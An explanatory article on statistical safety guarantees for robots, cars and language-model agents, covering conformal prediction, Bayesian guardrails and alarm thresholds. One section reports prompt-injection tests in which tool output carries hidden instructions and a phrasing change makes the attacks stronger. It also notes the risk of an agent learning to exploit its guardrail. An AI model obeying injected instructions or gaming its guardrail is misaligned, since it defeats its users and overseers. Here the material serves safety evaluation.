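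Dividing the failure probability among the steps tends to make margins too wide. In another simulation, with three pedestrians and 20 steps, all the predictions stayed within their margins in 498 of 500 test trajectories, although the method guaranteed only 475. A car with needlessly wide margins takes detours, or stops because no route is left. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, reduce this excess by varying the margins with the situation. For instance, a camera image may blur at high speed, so a fast car needs wider margins than a slow one. They combined these margins with equations for the vehicle's motion to calculate every position it could reach. For a simulated car on a hill and a tenth-scale racing car, the resulting regions were significantly smaller than with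 margins that varied only over time.

The planning method's most doubtful assumption is that the car does not affect the pedestrians. The recordings show how people walk when the car is not reacting to them, but a person may stop or jump aside when it comes close. Lindemann and colleagues suggest wider margins that remain valid if behaviour changes by up to a set amount, which someone has to choose.

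### Refusing an action when its risk may be too high

Both methods so far give a probability for an average run. A robot about to take a fast turn in a particular corridor could instead estimate the risk of that one action. But it does not know for certain how the world works, and different theories that fit its past observations can give very different risks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper limit on the risk under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. Their paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

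The method starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each. As observations come in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers that of the others. Suppose the robot now has three theories about the corridor floor:

| Theory | Probability after the observations | Risk of harm from the fast turn |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60% | 0.1% |
| Damp | 30% | 1% |
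| Freshly waxed | 10% | 50% |

The average risk, weighted by the probabilities, is about 5.4%. A robot with a limit of 10% per action would take the turn, and if the floor were waxed, it would have a 50% chance of hurting someone. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk under any theory that is still credible. If the theory that the floor is waxed counts as credible, the bound is 50% and the robot refuses the turn.

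The robot uses a number α to decide which theories are credible. It goes down the list from the most probable theory and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.05, the robot keeps all three theories. With α = 0.2, it drops the waxed-floor theory, because that theory's probability of 10% is less than a fifth of the combined 100%, and the bound falls to 1%.

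The bound is reliable only if the true theory stays on the credible list. When the observations come from the true theory, the probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every time. The observations don't have to be independent. If they are independent and identically distributed, a simpler rule can use the theory with the highest product of probability and risk, but this rule becomes valid only after some number of observations that the theorem does not specify.

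The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and the robot calculates the probabilities exactly. It also depends on "harm" already being defined. In a realistic AI system, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors as an open problem, and they also ask how to stop the agent that proposes the actions from learning to exploit them.

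Bengio and colleagues tested the idea by comparing several guardrails over 10,000 episodes of a small game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps without knowing which of 1,024 possible reward rules is in force. High rewards are good, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion, which ends the episode. A guardrail forbids any action whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds a limit. The episode also ends if the guardrail forbids all ten actions.

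With α near 0, the guardrail refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent with α near 1 because it refused little. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. This is a weak result for the method, because the guarantee applies only when α is tiny. Each of the 1,024 rules had the same prior, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024. Guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

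A guardrail that used the true rule also allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. Risk adds up over an episode, as it does over the hospital robot's day. If each of 25 actions had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the episode would end in one about 93% of the time.

### Searching for unsafe runs of a language-model agent

A language-model agent reads a request, calls tools such as a file system or a payment service, and continues until the task is done. It usually picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same request can lead to both safe and unsafe runs. Many safety tests nevertheless run each request only once, always choosing the most probable word. If an agent behaves unsafely in 1% of its runs on some request, even 59 random runs have a 55% chance of all being safe.

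Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, search for unsafe runs instead of waiting for them to turn up. Their program, BOA, treats all possible runs as a tree that branches wherever the model could continue differently. It follows the branches, carries out the tool calls in a test environment and has another language model judge whether each run is safe. It first explores widely, then concentrates on branches that look dangerous. It ignores runs that are too improbable compared with a typical run of the same length.

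Lin and colleagues call the result a safety score, but it is not a measurement of a single outcome like the force of a bump. It is the probability of a safe run, given that the run is probable enough to be within the search:

safety score = probability of the safe runs in the search / probability of all the runs in the search.

If the search covered every run, the score would be 1 − P(U) for that request, and the agent would be ε-safe on it when the score was at least 1 − ε. If the search misses some runs, the score can be misleading. Suppose the safe runs within the search have a total probability of 57% and the unsafe ones 3%. The score is 0.57/0.60 = 0.95, but P(U) could be anything from 3% to 43%, depending on the runs outside the search. In the paper, ε is the cutoff for improbable runs, not a limit on failures.

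The researchers tried BOA on 72 requests from an existing safety benchmark with four models released in 2024. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters had the highest average score, 0.53, followed by Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, at 0.52. These averages are a poor guide to safety in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many requests that some or all of the models had handled unsafely. A more informative result is that the same Llama model scored 0.88 on the requests where all four models had passed the usual single-run test, so the search found unsafe behaviour that the single run had missed.

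It is less clear how much unsafe behaviour there was. Lin and colleagues' definition weights each run by its probability, but they describe the score in their experiments as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. Because the search targets dangerous branches, an unweighted fraction would make an agent look less safe than it is.

The score can also show whether a defence works. On seven cases in which text from a tool contained hidden instructions, a prompt that told the model not to trust such text had these effects:

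| Model | No defence | With the specific defence | With a general safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 |

The general reminder made the smallest model slightly worse. The attacks also became more effective when the researchers removed the phrase telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score without a defense fell from 0.423 to 0.086, perhaps because models have learned to resist that phrase. A score of 1.000 means the search found no unsafe run on seven cases within ten minutes per request, but it does not put a limit on P(U) for other attacks.

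### Meeting a limit that the user sets

BOA measures an agent without changing it, but a developer can also build the limit into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints (2025)* describes a procedure that splits the available prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on one set and uses the other to test whether the model meets the safety constraint with the required confidence. If the model fails the test, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the original model.

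*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user limits the probability of breaking each constraint, for example to at most 1% for harmful replies. A second model classifies the situation, and the system measures how often these classifications are wrong on labelled test data. It uses the error rates to calculate the probability of harm for each possible output, then chooses the best output that stays within the limit. The same test data is also used in training, so the framework corrects the statistics for this reuse.

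Suppose 10% of a chatbot's draft replies are harmful. The classifier labels 2% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones as harmless. By Bayes' rule, a reply with that label is harmful with probability

(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.25%,

which is well under 1%. But if the classifier has learned from these same examples, its error rates on new replies may be higher. Kim and colleagues therefore ask, for every example, whether a small change in the classifier's output would change the label, and they count the doubtful cases in the least favourable way. Say this raises the 2% to as much as 9%, or lowers it to 1%, and lowers the 90% to 85%. Their formula puts the high value in the numerator and the low values in the denominator, which gives about 1.2%. The chatbot then has to choose a different reply.

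The error rates provably lie within these ranges if the "small change" is large enough and the examples resemble the real inputs closely enough. How large the change must be depends on the quality of the examples and on how sharply the classifier's output can change when its input changes. The user also supplies the 10% figure. If half of the drafts were harmful, about 2.2% of the replies that the same classifier labelled harmless would be harmful, even before any correction.

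In experiments on production planning, reinforcement learning and text generation, Kim and colleagues report outcomes up to 28, 140 and 3 times safer, respectively, than those of earlier methods with similar performance. They also found that more labelled examples predictably improved the trade-off between safety and performance. These ratios are best cases and compare one method with another. An agent that fails 140 times less often than a rival can still exceed its limit, so a user who needs at most 1% of replies to be harmful would still want to count failures on fresh examples, and would need 299 examples if none of the replies were harmful.

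## The definition for a warning system

A machine that cannot keep its own failures rare may still be able to announce them in time for someone to step in. Luo and colleagues call a warning system w ε-safe, for some ε strictly between 0 and 1, if

Pr[w(Y) = 1 | f(Z) < f₀] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here w(Y) is 1 if the system gives a warning and 0 if it does not. Luo and colleagues suggest using such a system with a robot barista. With ε = 0.05, the system has to give a warning before at least 95% of the pours that would spill hot coffee.

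Luo and colleagues add that the alarm is ε-safe "with respect to" Y, Z, f and f₀. If an engineer installs a new version of the prediction software, Y changes, and the old evidence about the miss rate no longer applies, even if the alarm threshold stays the same. The definition also requires that unsafe situations be possible, because the miss rate is a fraction of those situations. It is undefined for a barista that never spills.

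A driver who hears no alarm may instead want to know how likely danger is, given the silence. In the earlier log of 1,000 driving situations, 1 of the 883 situations without an alarm was unsafe, or about 0.1%. If unsafe situations were ten times as common and the alarm had the same miss and false-alarm rates, it would be just as ε-safe, but 10 of the 730 situations without an alarm would be unsafe, or about 1.4%.

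### What the alarm can see

Any warning must come before Z happens, so w depends only on Y, which a simulator or another model computes from the current observations, X. In an illustration by Luo and colleagues, the model predicts that another car will move to the left, and the alarm depends on that predicted path even though the car may move to the right.

Real predictions come with no guarantee of accuracy, and the definition does not require one. Even a poor predictor can be part of an ε-safe system if the alarm sounds often enough to make up for its errors.

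The alarm also has access to X only through Y. If Y contains only each vehicle's direction of motion, a brake light recorded by the camera cannot set off the alarm. The definition does not restrict what Y contains, so the designer can solve this by having the model include more information in Y.

### The future without a warning

Suppose the driver can now hear the alarm in the same 1,000 situations and always brakes in time when it sounds. The 19 dangerous approaches that the alarm caught now end with a safe gap, so the log contains just one unsafe situation, the one the alarm missed. Judged by these outcomes, the alarm looks worse because the driver responded to it. Its miss rate is 1 out of 1, or 100%, and its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 117 out of 999, or 11.7%, because the 19 useful warnings now count as false.

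Luo and colleagues avoid this by excluding warnings from Z, so the 19 approaches count as unsafe whether or not the driver prevented them. But once a driver has reacted to an alarm, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so engineers have to estimate the miss rate from drives on which the alarm ran silently or not at all.

Luo and colleagues describe unsafe situations in two ways. Their abstract refers to situations that are unsafe "in the absence of corrective action", while the set-up for their definition refers to the absence of a warning. The two differ when a driver reacts without being warned. For example, an attentive driver might see the car ahead slow down and brake unprompted, so that the gap never falls below 12 metres. This situation is safe under the set-up, so an alarm would be false, but it is unsafe under the abstract's wording, so silence would be a miss.

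The set-up's version is the one that can be tested on recorded drives, because the recordings include whatever the drivers did on their own. But the result then depends on the drivers. A drowsy driver gets into dangers that an attentive one would have avoided without an alarm, so an alarm that is 0.05-safe for attentive drivers may not be for drowsy ones.

### An alarm that always sounds

An alarm can meet the definition without distinguishing unsafe situations from safe ones. Luo and colleagues note that an alarm that sounds in every situation is ε-safe for every ε, because it misses nothing, but is useless. An alarm with no sensors could also roll a twenty-sided die and stay silent only on a 1. It would be 0.05-safe because it would miss 5% of unsafe situations, but it would also sound in 95% of safe ones.

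For this reason, Luo and colleagues want their method to provably achieve ε-safety for a small ε, such as 0.02, and also to have a low false-alarm rate. They set no figure for the false-alarm rate, which they give lower priority because an unnecessary warning might only be an inconvenience, while a missed one can lead to catastrophe. A hospital or car maker buying an alarm would need to specify both rates, for example a miss rate of at most 5% and a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. Whether any alarm can meet both limits depends on how good the predictions are.

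Experience in industry suggests that "inconvenience" is often too mild a word. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) discusses the automatic systems that shut down part of a chemical plant when they detect danger. A spurious trip is a shutdown when there is no danger. Frequent spurious trips reduce production and make operators distrust the system and sometimes bypass it, and every restart is another opportunity for human error. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives an example from the railways. After a spurious trip of the signalling system, people control the trains manually for a while, and a wrong decision can let two trains onto the same section of track.

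The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, therefore requires a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. According to Ye, safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they are preoccupied with the probability that the system fails to act. The standard's rate is the number of false trips per unit of time, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which the alarm sounds. For example, an alarm that makes a decision every second and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would give about 36 false alarms an hour.

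### Sun's version and a corrected pair

Sun restates the definition for warning systems as

P[w(Z) = 1 | φ(Z) ≤ φ₀] ≥ 1 − ε.

The condition after the bar is the one that marks a safe outcome in Sun's agent definition. Suppose the hospital applies both definitions literally to its delivery robot, with a force threshold of 50 newtons and ε = 0.01 for the robot and 0.05 for the alarm. The alarm would have to sound in at least 95% of the deliveries that stay within 50 newtons, and therefore in at least 94% of all deliveries, but it could stay silent before every bump above 50 newtons.

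The formula also has w(Z) where the original has w(Y), which would make the alarm depend on the outcome. In the accompanying text, Sun calls φ a surrogate safety score, but in the original the surrogate is g(Y), and the unsafe event depends on the true score f(Z). If the unsafe event depended on the surrogate instead, the guarantee would be empty, because an alarm that sounds whenever the predicted score is bad will never miss a bad predicted score, however wrong the predictions are.

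In two smaller changes, Z now stands for the agent's state, with no mention of warnings, and the threshold is written as f₀ in one line and φ₀ in the next.

Taken literally, the formula concerns the false positive rate, as Sun's text says, but it requires that rate to be at least 1 − ε. False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues do so once, when they write that about 30 unsafe examples are enough for "a 5% false positive rate", although their calculation is about false negatives.

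A consistent pair needs a single score and a single meaning of Z. With Z, Y and f as Luo and colleagues use them:

- An agent is ε_a-safe if P[f(Z) ≥ f₀] ≥ 1 − ε_a.
- A warning system is ε_w-safe if P[w(Y) = 1 | f(Z) < f₀] ≥ 1 − ε_w.

For a danger score such as Sun's φ, the agent's condition is φ(Z) ≤ φ₀ and the alarm's is φ(Z) > φ₀. Z excludes warnings, so ε_a describes the agent on its own. The risk changes once someone acts on the alarm.

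### The same alarm before and after a repair

Because neither definition implies the other, making an agent safer can cause its alarm to fail. Suppose a robot barista often overfills cups, and its alarm mainly reacts to how full the cup is. In 1,000 pours, the robot spills 300 times. Overfilling causes 290 of the spills, and the alarm sounds before all of them. The other 10 happen because a customer knocks the robot's arm, and the alarm sounds before only one of those, by chance. A technician then repairs the valve that caused the overfilling but does not change the alarm.

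| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Spills in 1,000 pours | 300 | 10 |
| Spills with a warning | 291 | 1 |
| Spills without a warning | 9 | 9 |
| Probability of a spill | 30% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 3% | 90% |
| False alarms | 70 of 700 clean pours | 99 of 990 clean pours |

Suppose both limits are 0.05. Before the repair, the robot is reckless and fails the agent definition, but its alarm passes the warning definition. The repair reverses both results. It also makes the alarm useless, because the alarm now sounds before 10% of spills and 10% of clean pours and so can't help predict which pours will spill.

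The repair did no harm, though a manager who looked only at the miss rate would conclude that it had made things worse. Customers still get coffee on their hands without warning 9 times in 1,000 pours, and nearly all of the other 291 spills have disappeared. The miss rate rose because the technician removed the dangers that the alarm was good at predicting. A miss rate depends on the mix of dangers as well as on the alarm, and when an agent becomes safer, the dangers that remain may be mostly the ones that are hard to predict.

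### Probability of failure on demand

Safety engineers have long used a conditional probability of the same form. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems first published in 1998, limits the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A demand is an event that requires the system to act, such as a gas leak. If the demand is the unsafe event U and the failure is a missed alarm, the PFD corresponds to P(no alarm | U).

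*Functional Safety*, a course text (Lundteigen, 2026), includes a specification for a gas alarm with a PFD below 0.01, which would correspond to ε_w = 0.01. The standard has four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers PFDs from 0.01 to just under 0.1, and each further level is ten times stricter. Luo and colleagues' example values of ε, 0.05 and 0.02, would both fall in level 1. To qualify for that level, an alarm would also have to meet the standard's requirements for hardware, software development and testing.

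The two probabilities can have different denominators, as in the gas alarm example. A demand on the alarm occurs only when gas reaches the detector. If a leak drifts past the detector, the alarm's silence is not a failure on demand, but it is a miss if the unsafe event is the leak itself. If 30% of leaks never reach a detector, the alarm could meet its PFD of 0.01 and still have a miss rate of over 30%.

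The standard also applies PFD only where demands occur less than once a year on average. For more frequent demands, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. A driver in city traffic probably gets too close to another vehicle more than once a year, so a driver alarm would fall under the hourly measure. Lundteigen and Rausand ask why the threshold is one year, and note that PFD may also work for some systems with more frequent demands. The definition of an ε-safe alarm has no threshold for how often demands occur.

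A deeper difference is that the 2010 edition of the standard defines PFD as a form of unavailability, the probability that a system is not in a state to do its job. Lundteigen and Rausand average this probability over the interval τ between regular tests:

PFD_avg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt.

Suppose a gas detector breaks down unnoticed once in 20 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. The probability that it is broken rises from 0 just after a test to about 5% just before the next, and averages about 2.5%. Testing it every three months would cut the average to about 0.6%. More frequent tests of this kind would not improve an alarm that is in working order but misjudges one dangerous approach in ten.

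In the chapter *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* of a draft book on critical systems, Ladkin (2017) argues mathematically that the standard's average PFD differs from the probability that software fails on a given demand. The standard averages over time, but demands happen at isolated instants that together take up no time, so software that is ready when a demand arrives but then gives the wrong answer adds nothing to the average. By this reasoning, a gas alarm that never goes out of service but misreads every tenth leak would have an average PFD of 0 and a miss rate of 10%.

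The standard's notes make this reading less certain. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes them as including failures caused by the demand itself, with a separate probability per demand. *Probability of Failure on Demand PFD*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces a 2013 ISO definition that also covers failures before the demand and failures due to it.

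It is still unclear whether a wrong prediction counts as one of these failures. The standard treats every software failure as systematic, meaning that a design fault causes it and it recurs whenever the same input does. According to Lundteigen, PFD only partly covers systematic failures. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence.

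Ladkin argues, against some engineers, that probability has a place in judging software whose errors are systematic, because the inputs can arrive at random even if the software always responds to each one in the same way. The definition of an ε-safe alarm relies on the same idea. The function w can be a fixed rule, and the probability then comes from the situations it is applied to.

Anyone using a supplier's PFD as a value for ε_w should check whether it includes wrong answers as well as breakdowns, since both leave a person without a warning. If an alarm is out of service 0.5% of the time, independently of any danger, and misses 5% of unsafe situations when it is working, its total miss rate is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05, or about 5.5%. The complete alarm is therefore not 0.05-safe, even though its decision rule is.

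## Setting the alarm threshold from past unsafe cases

A designer with a surrogate score still has to decide how low it must be for the alarm to sound. Designers commonly try different thresholds on past cases with known outcomes and keep one that misses few of the unsafe cases. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo and colleagues object that this gives no guarantee about new cases. Suppose 30 past situations on the road were unsafe, and the designer sets the alarm to sound at or below the second-highest of their surrogate scores. The alarm would have missed only one of the 30, or 3.3%. But the chance that it misses the next unsafe situation is 2 in 31, or 6.5%, which exceeds a 5% limit.

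Luo and colleagues' Algorithm 1 sets the threshold so that this chance stays within the limit.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The algorithm needs the prediction for the new case and a set of past cases, each with a prediction Y and the outcome Z that followed. The past cases serve as a calibration set, separate from the recordings used to train the prediction software, although Luo and colleagues call these cases training data.

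1. Keep only the past cases that turned out unsafe, those with f(Z) < f₀, and list their surrogate scores g(Y). Let M be the number of scores on the list.
2. Count how many of the M scores are exactly equal to the new case's score. Draw a whole number R at random from 0 up to this count, with every value equally likely.
3. Compute q = (number of the M scores below the new one + R + 1) / (M + 1).
4. Sound the alarm if q ≤ 1 − ε. Otherwise stay silent.

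If no scores are equal, R is 0 and the numerator is the new case's rank. The rank is 1 if the new score is lower than all the past unsafe scores and M + 1 if it is higher than all of them. Low scores predict danger, so a high rank means the new case looks safer than most of the past unsafe cases. The alarm stays silent only if the new case scores higher than about a 1 − ε share of them.

The random number R matters when predictions are coarse enough to tie. Suppose the system predicts gaps in whole metres and the new prediction is 12 metres. Of 30 past unsafe cases, 27 had lower predictions and 3 had exactly 12. The new case could then have rank 28, 29, 30 or 31, and R determines which. If the alarm is silent only at rank 31, it sounds with probability 3/4, so two identical predictions can have different results.

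A designer can instead make the alarm sound at every tie, which never raises the miss rate but may cause more false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) uses this rule for cameras that look for fire and smoke. Its scores are higher when there is more danger, and the alarm sounds when a score is at or above a cutoff taken from past images that contained fire or smoke.

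If no scores are tied, Algorithm 1 amounts to a fixed alarm threshold. This threshold is the k-th lowest of the M past scores, where k is (1 − ε)(M + 1) rounded down. The designer can calculate it once and store it in the car.

### Why the miss rate stays within the limit

The miss rate of Algorithm 1 is at most ε + 1/(M + 1), by Proposition 1 of the paper. The miss rate concerns only unsafe situations, so suppose the new case is unsafe. The new case and the M past unsafe cases make M + 1 unsafe cases in total.

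If all the cases, safe and unsafe, are exchangeable, then the unsafe cases are also exchangeable among themselves. Luo and colleagues assume this, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it. Swapping two unsafe cases doesn't change which places in the sequence are unsafe. The orders before and after the swap were equally probable, so they remain equally probable once we know which places are unsafe.

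As in the earlier example with three past cases, the new case therefore has probability 1/(M + 1) of having each of the M + 1 ranks. Ties do not change this, because R spreads the new case evenly over the tied ranks.

The alarm is silent at the ranks above (1 − ε)(M + 1). The number of these ranks is ε(M + 1), rounded up to a whole number, which is always less than ε(M + 1) + 1. Multiplying by the probability of each rank gives

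miss rate = ⌈ε(M + 1)⌉ / (M + 1) < ε + 1/(M + 1).

The term 1/(M + 1), which Luo and colleagues call the discretization error, accounts for the rounding. To meet a target ε*, they run the algorithm with ε = ε* − 1/(M + 1).

### A guarantee that does not need good predictions

The proof uses the order of the scores and does not require them to be accurate. Suppose a faulty predictor gets the scores backwards, predicting gaps of 40 to 60 metres in situations that turn out unsafe and 15 to 35 metres in safe ones. If the alarm sounds whenever the predicted gap is at or below the highest of 30 past unsafe scores, its threshold will be near 60 metres. It will miss the next unsafe situation with probability 1/31, the same as with any other predictor, but it will also sound in every safe situation.

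If the surrogate score is a random number, a new safe case is also equally likely to have any rank, so the alarm sounds in 30 out of 31 safe situations. Luo and colleagues tried this with their grasping robot, and the miss rate stayed within its limit while the alarm sounded almost all the time. If the predictor never predicts more than 14 metres for unsafe situations or less than 20 for safe ones, the same method gives no false alarms. Better predictions reduce false alarms, but the limit on misses is the same for all three predictors.

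The method also corrects for predictors that use different scales. Sandireddy compared two publicly available fire detectors that give each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. With the alarm threshold fixed at 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Calibrating for a 5% miss rate gave typical thresholds of 0.277 for the first and 0.420 for the second, which a user could not have worked out without labelled images.

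### Thirty cases, nineteen and eighteen

With 30 unsafe cases and a target of 5%, Luo and colleagues' rule gives ε = 0.05 − 1/31, or about 0.018. The alarm is silent at ranks above 0.982 × 31 ≈ 30.5, which means only at rank 31. It therefore sounds at every score up to the highest of the 30, and its miss rate is 1/31, or about 3.2%. If a designer set ε to 0.05 instead, the alarm would also be silent at rank 30, and the miss rate would be 2/31, as in the example of tuning by hand.

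The standard conformal cutoff avoids the subtraction. It keeps the alarm silent at ε*(M + 1) ranks, rounded down, so the miss rate cannot exceed ε*. The table compares the two rules for a 5% target.

| Unsafe cases | Algorithm 1 sounds up to | Miss rate | Standard cutoff sounds up to | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Any score | 0% | Any score | 0% |
| 19 | Any score | 0% | Highest past score | 5.0% |
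| 20 | Highest past score | 4.8% | Highest past score | 4.8% |
| 30 | Highest past score | 3.2% | Highest past score | 3.2% |
| 39 | Highest past score | 2.5% | Second highest | 5.0% |
| 40 | Second highest | 4.9% | Second highest | 4.9% |
| 100 | Fifth highest | 5.0% | Fifth highest | 5.0% |

With 18 past unsafe cases, an alarm that stayed silent at just one rank would have a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is over the 5% limit, so both alarms must always sound. With 19 cases, staying silent at one rank gives a miss rate of exactly 5%, which the definition allows. The standard cutoff keeps the alarm silent at that rank, but Algorithm 1 subtracts 1/20 from 0.05, which leaves ε = 0, so its alarm always sounds.

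The two rules differ only when ε*(M + 1) is a whole number, which for a 5% target happens at 19, 39, 59 cases and so on. At those sizes no rounding is needed, so the subtraction makes Algorithm 1 stricter than necessary, and adding one more unsafe case removes the difference.

### The minimum number of unsafe cases

The same reasoning gives a minimum for any target. An alarm that follows the ranking and is ever silent must be silent at one rank or more, so its miss rate is at least 1/(M + 1). To keep this within ε*, the designer needs

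M ≥ 1/ε* − 1.

The minimum is 9 unsafe cases for a limit of 10%, 19 for 5%, 49 for 2% and 99 for 1%. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the same minimum for sorting images into classes. With fewer cases, the cutoff becomes infinite. Algorithm 1, as Luo and colleagues set it up, needs one more case than this minimum.

An alarm set from the minimum number of unsafe cases may not be a good one, because it sounds up to the highest past unsafe score and so depends heavily on a single case. If the predicted gap in one of the 19 situations was badly wrong, at 70 metres, the alarm will sound at every prediction up to 70 metres. With 39 cases, one such outlier can lie above the standard cutoff without affecting it, and with 100 cases four can. Luo and colleagues found that about 1.5/ε* − 1 unsafe cases were enough in practice,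 or 29 for a 5% target.

Only unsafe cases count toward these numbers, so collecting enough of them takes longer when an agent is safer. If 2% of a car's situations are unsafe, collecting 19 unsafe cases takes about 950 recorded situations. If only one in 10,000 is unsafe, it takes about 190,000.

When unsafe cases are this scarce, holding some back from training also hurts. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the same unsafe examples, about 25, both to learn what danger looks like and to set the threshold.

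Nineteen unsafe cases is also far fewer than the 59 failure-free runs an agent needed for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. But the 5% limit from 19 cases holds only on average over calibration sets, as it did for the robot's 19 test deliveries.

### Calibrating one class at a time

Algorithm 1 is a form of class-conditional conformal prediction, which is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction.

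Standard conformal prediction gives each new case a set of possible labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over all cases. This guarantee would be too weak for an alarm. If 2% of a car's situations are unsafe, a system that labels every situation "safe" is wrong only 2% of the time, so it would satisfy an overall limit of 5% while missing every unsafe situation.

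Ding and colleagues show that the errors can be very uneven. They applied the standard method to photographs of many kinds of objects, aiming for sets that contained the right label 90% of the time. The sets did so for 89.8% of the photographs overall, but for 99.2% of the flamingos and only 50.8% of the water jugs.

The class-conditional method groups past cases by class and ranks the new case within each group. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that the limit on errors then holds within every class, and notes that this lets the user control the equivalents of misses and false alarms separately. For a car, the classes are "safe" and "unsafe", and the alarm sounds unless the ranking rules out "unsafe". With a limit of 5% and fewer than 19 past unsafe cases, the ranking can never rule out "unsafe", so the alarm always sounds.

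Algorithm 1 uses only the unsafe cases. A designer could use the safe cases in the same way to limit false alarms, but the two limits may conflict. Suppose the unsafe cases require the alarm to sound at every predicted gap up to 14 metres, while the safe cases allow it to sound only below 11 metres. No single threshold satisfies both limits. At a prediction of 12 metres, the class-conditional method would return both labels, but an alarm has to either sound or stay silent.

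### Why the share of unsafe cases can differ

The share of unsafe cases does not affect the threshold, because line 1 of Algorithm 1 discards the safe cases. Strictly, a change in this share between calibration and use violates Luo and colleagues' assumption that the whole sequence, including the safe cases, is exchangeable. If half of the calibration cases are unsafe but only 2% of new ones are, a case's position in the sequence helps predict whether it is unsafe. But the proof uses only the exchangeability of the unsafe cases with one another.

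If a carmaker takes all its unsafe cases from accident reports, it will probably set the alarm threshold too low. In most accidents the gap shrank to nothing, and the predicted gaps were probably small too. Situations in which the gap fell only to 9 metres also count as unsafe, but nobody reports them, so the calibration scores would be too low. The alarm would catch most of the approaches that lead to accidents but could miss far more than 5% of all unsafe situations. To avoid this, the carmaker could record every situation in which the gap fell below 10 metres, or a random sample of them.

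### Too few cases and a coin toss

A designer with fewer than 19 unsafe cases can still meet a 5% limit without sounding the alarm every time. With 9 cases, for example, an alarm that sounds up to their highest score has a miss rate of 1/10, twice the limit. The designer can halve this to 5% by having the system toss a coin in every situation. On heads the alarm sounds regardless of the prediction, and on tails it sounds only up to that highest score. However, the alarm then sounds in at least half of all safe situations, even if the predictor is perfect.

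By Proposition 2 of the paper, no alarm that relies on ranks can do better. If T is the number of past unsafe cases, an ε-safe alarm of this kind has a false-alarm rate of at least

1 − (1 + T)ε.

For ε = 0.05 and T = 9 cases, this is 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50%. With 4 cases it is 75%, and with none it is 95%, the same rate as the earlier alarm that rolls a twenty-sided die.

To prove it, let γ be the probability that the alarm follows the ranking instead of sounding regardless. If the ranking leads to silence for at least one rank, the miss rate is at least γ/(T + 1), so keeping it within ε requires γ to be at most (T + 1)ε. The alarm sounds regardless with probability 1 − γ, even in safe situations, so its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − γ, which is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. If the ranking never leads to silence, the false-alarm rate is 100% and the bound still holds.

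Luo and colleagues conclude that Algorithm 1 is asymptotically optimal. With T unsafe cases, it can limit the miss rate to roughly 1/T, and a rank-based alarm with a much smaller limit would sound almost all the time. This result concerns how many cases are necessary. For a 5% target, the lower bound on false alarms is zero or negative from 19 cases on, so it can't be used to predict how many false alarms to expect.

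### Can an alarm do better by using the size of the scores?

An alarm that relies on ranks ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose the nine past unsafe cases had predicted gaps between 3 and 5 metres. New predictions of 5.1 metres and 80 metres would both have rank 10, and it seems wasteful to treat them alike.

In the supplement to the 2022 workshop paper, Luo and colleagues argued that any alarm whose guarantee holds for every distribution should depend only on the order of the scores. The extended version proves Proposition 2 only for rank-based alarms and conjectures that it holds for all others.

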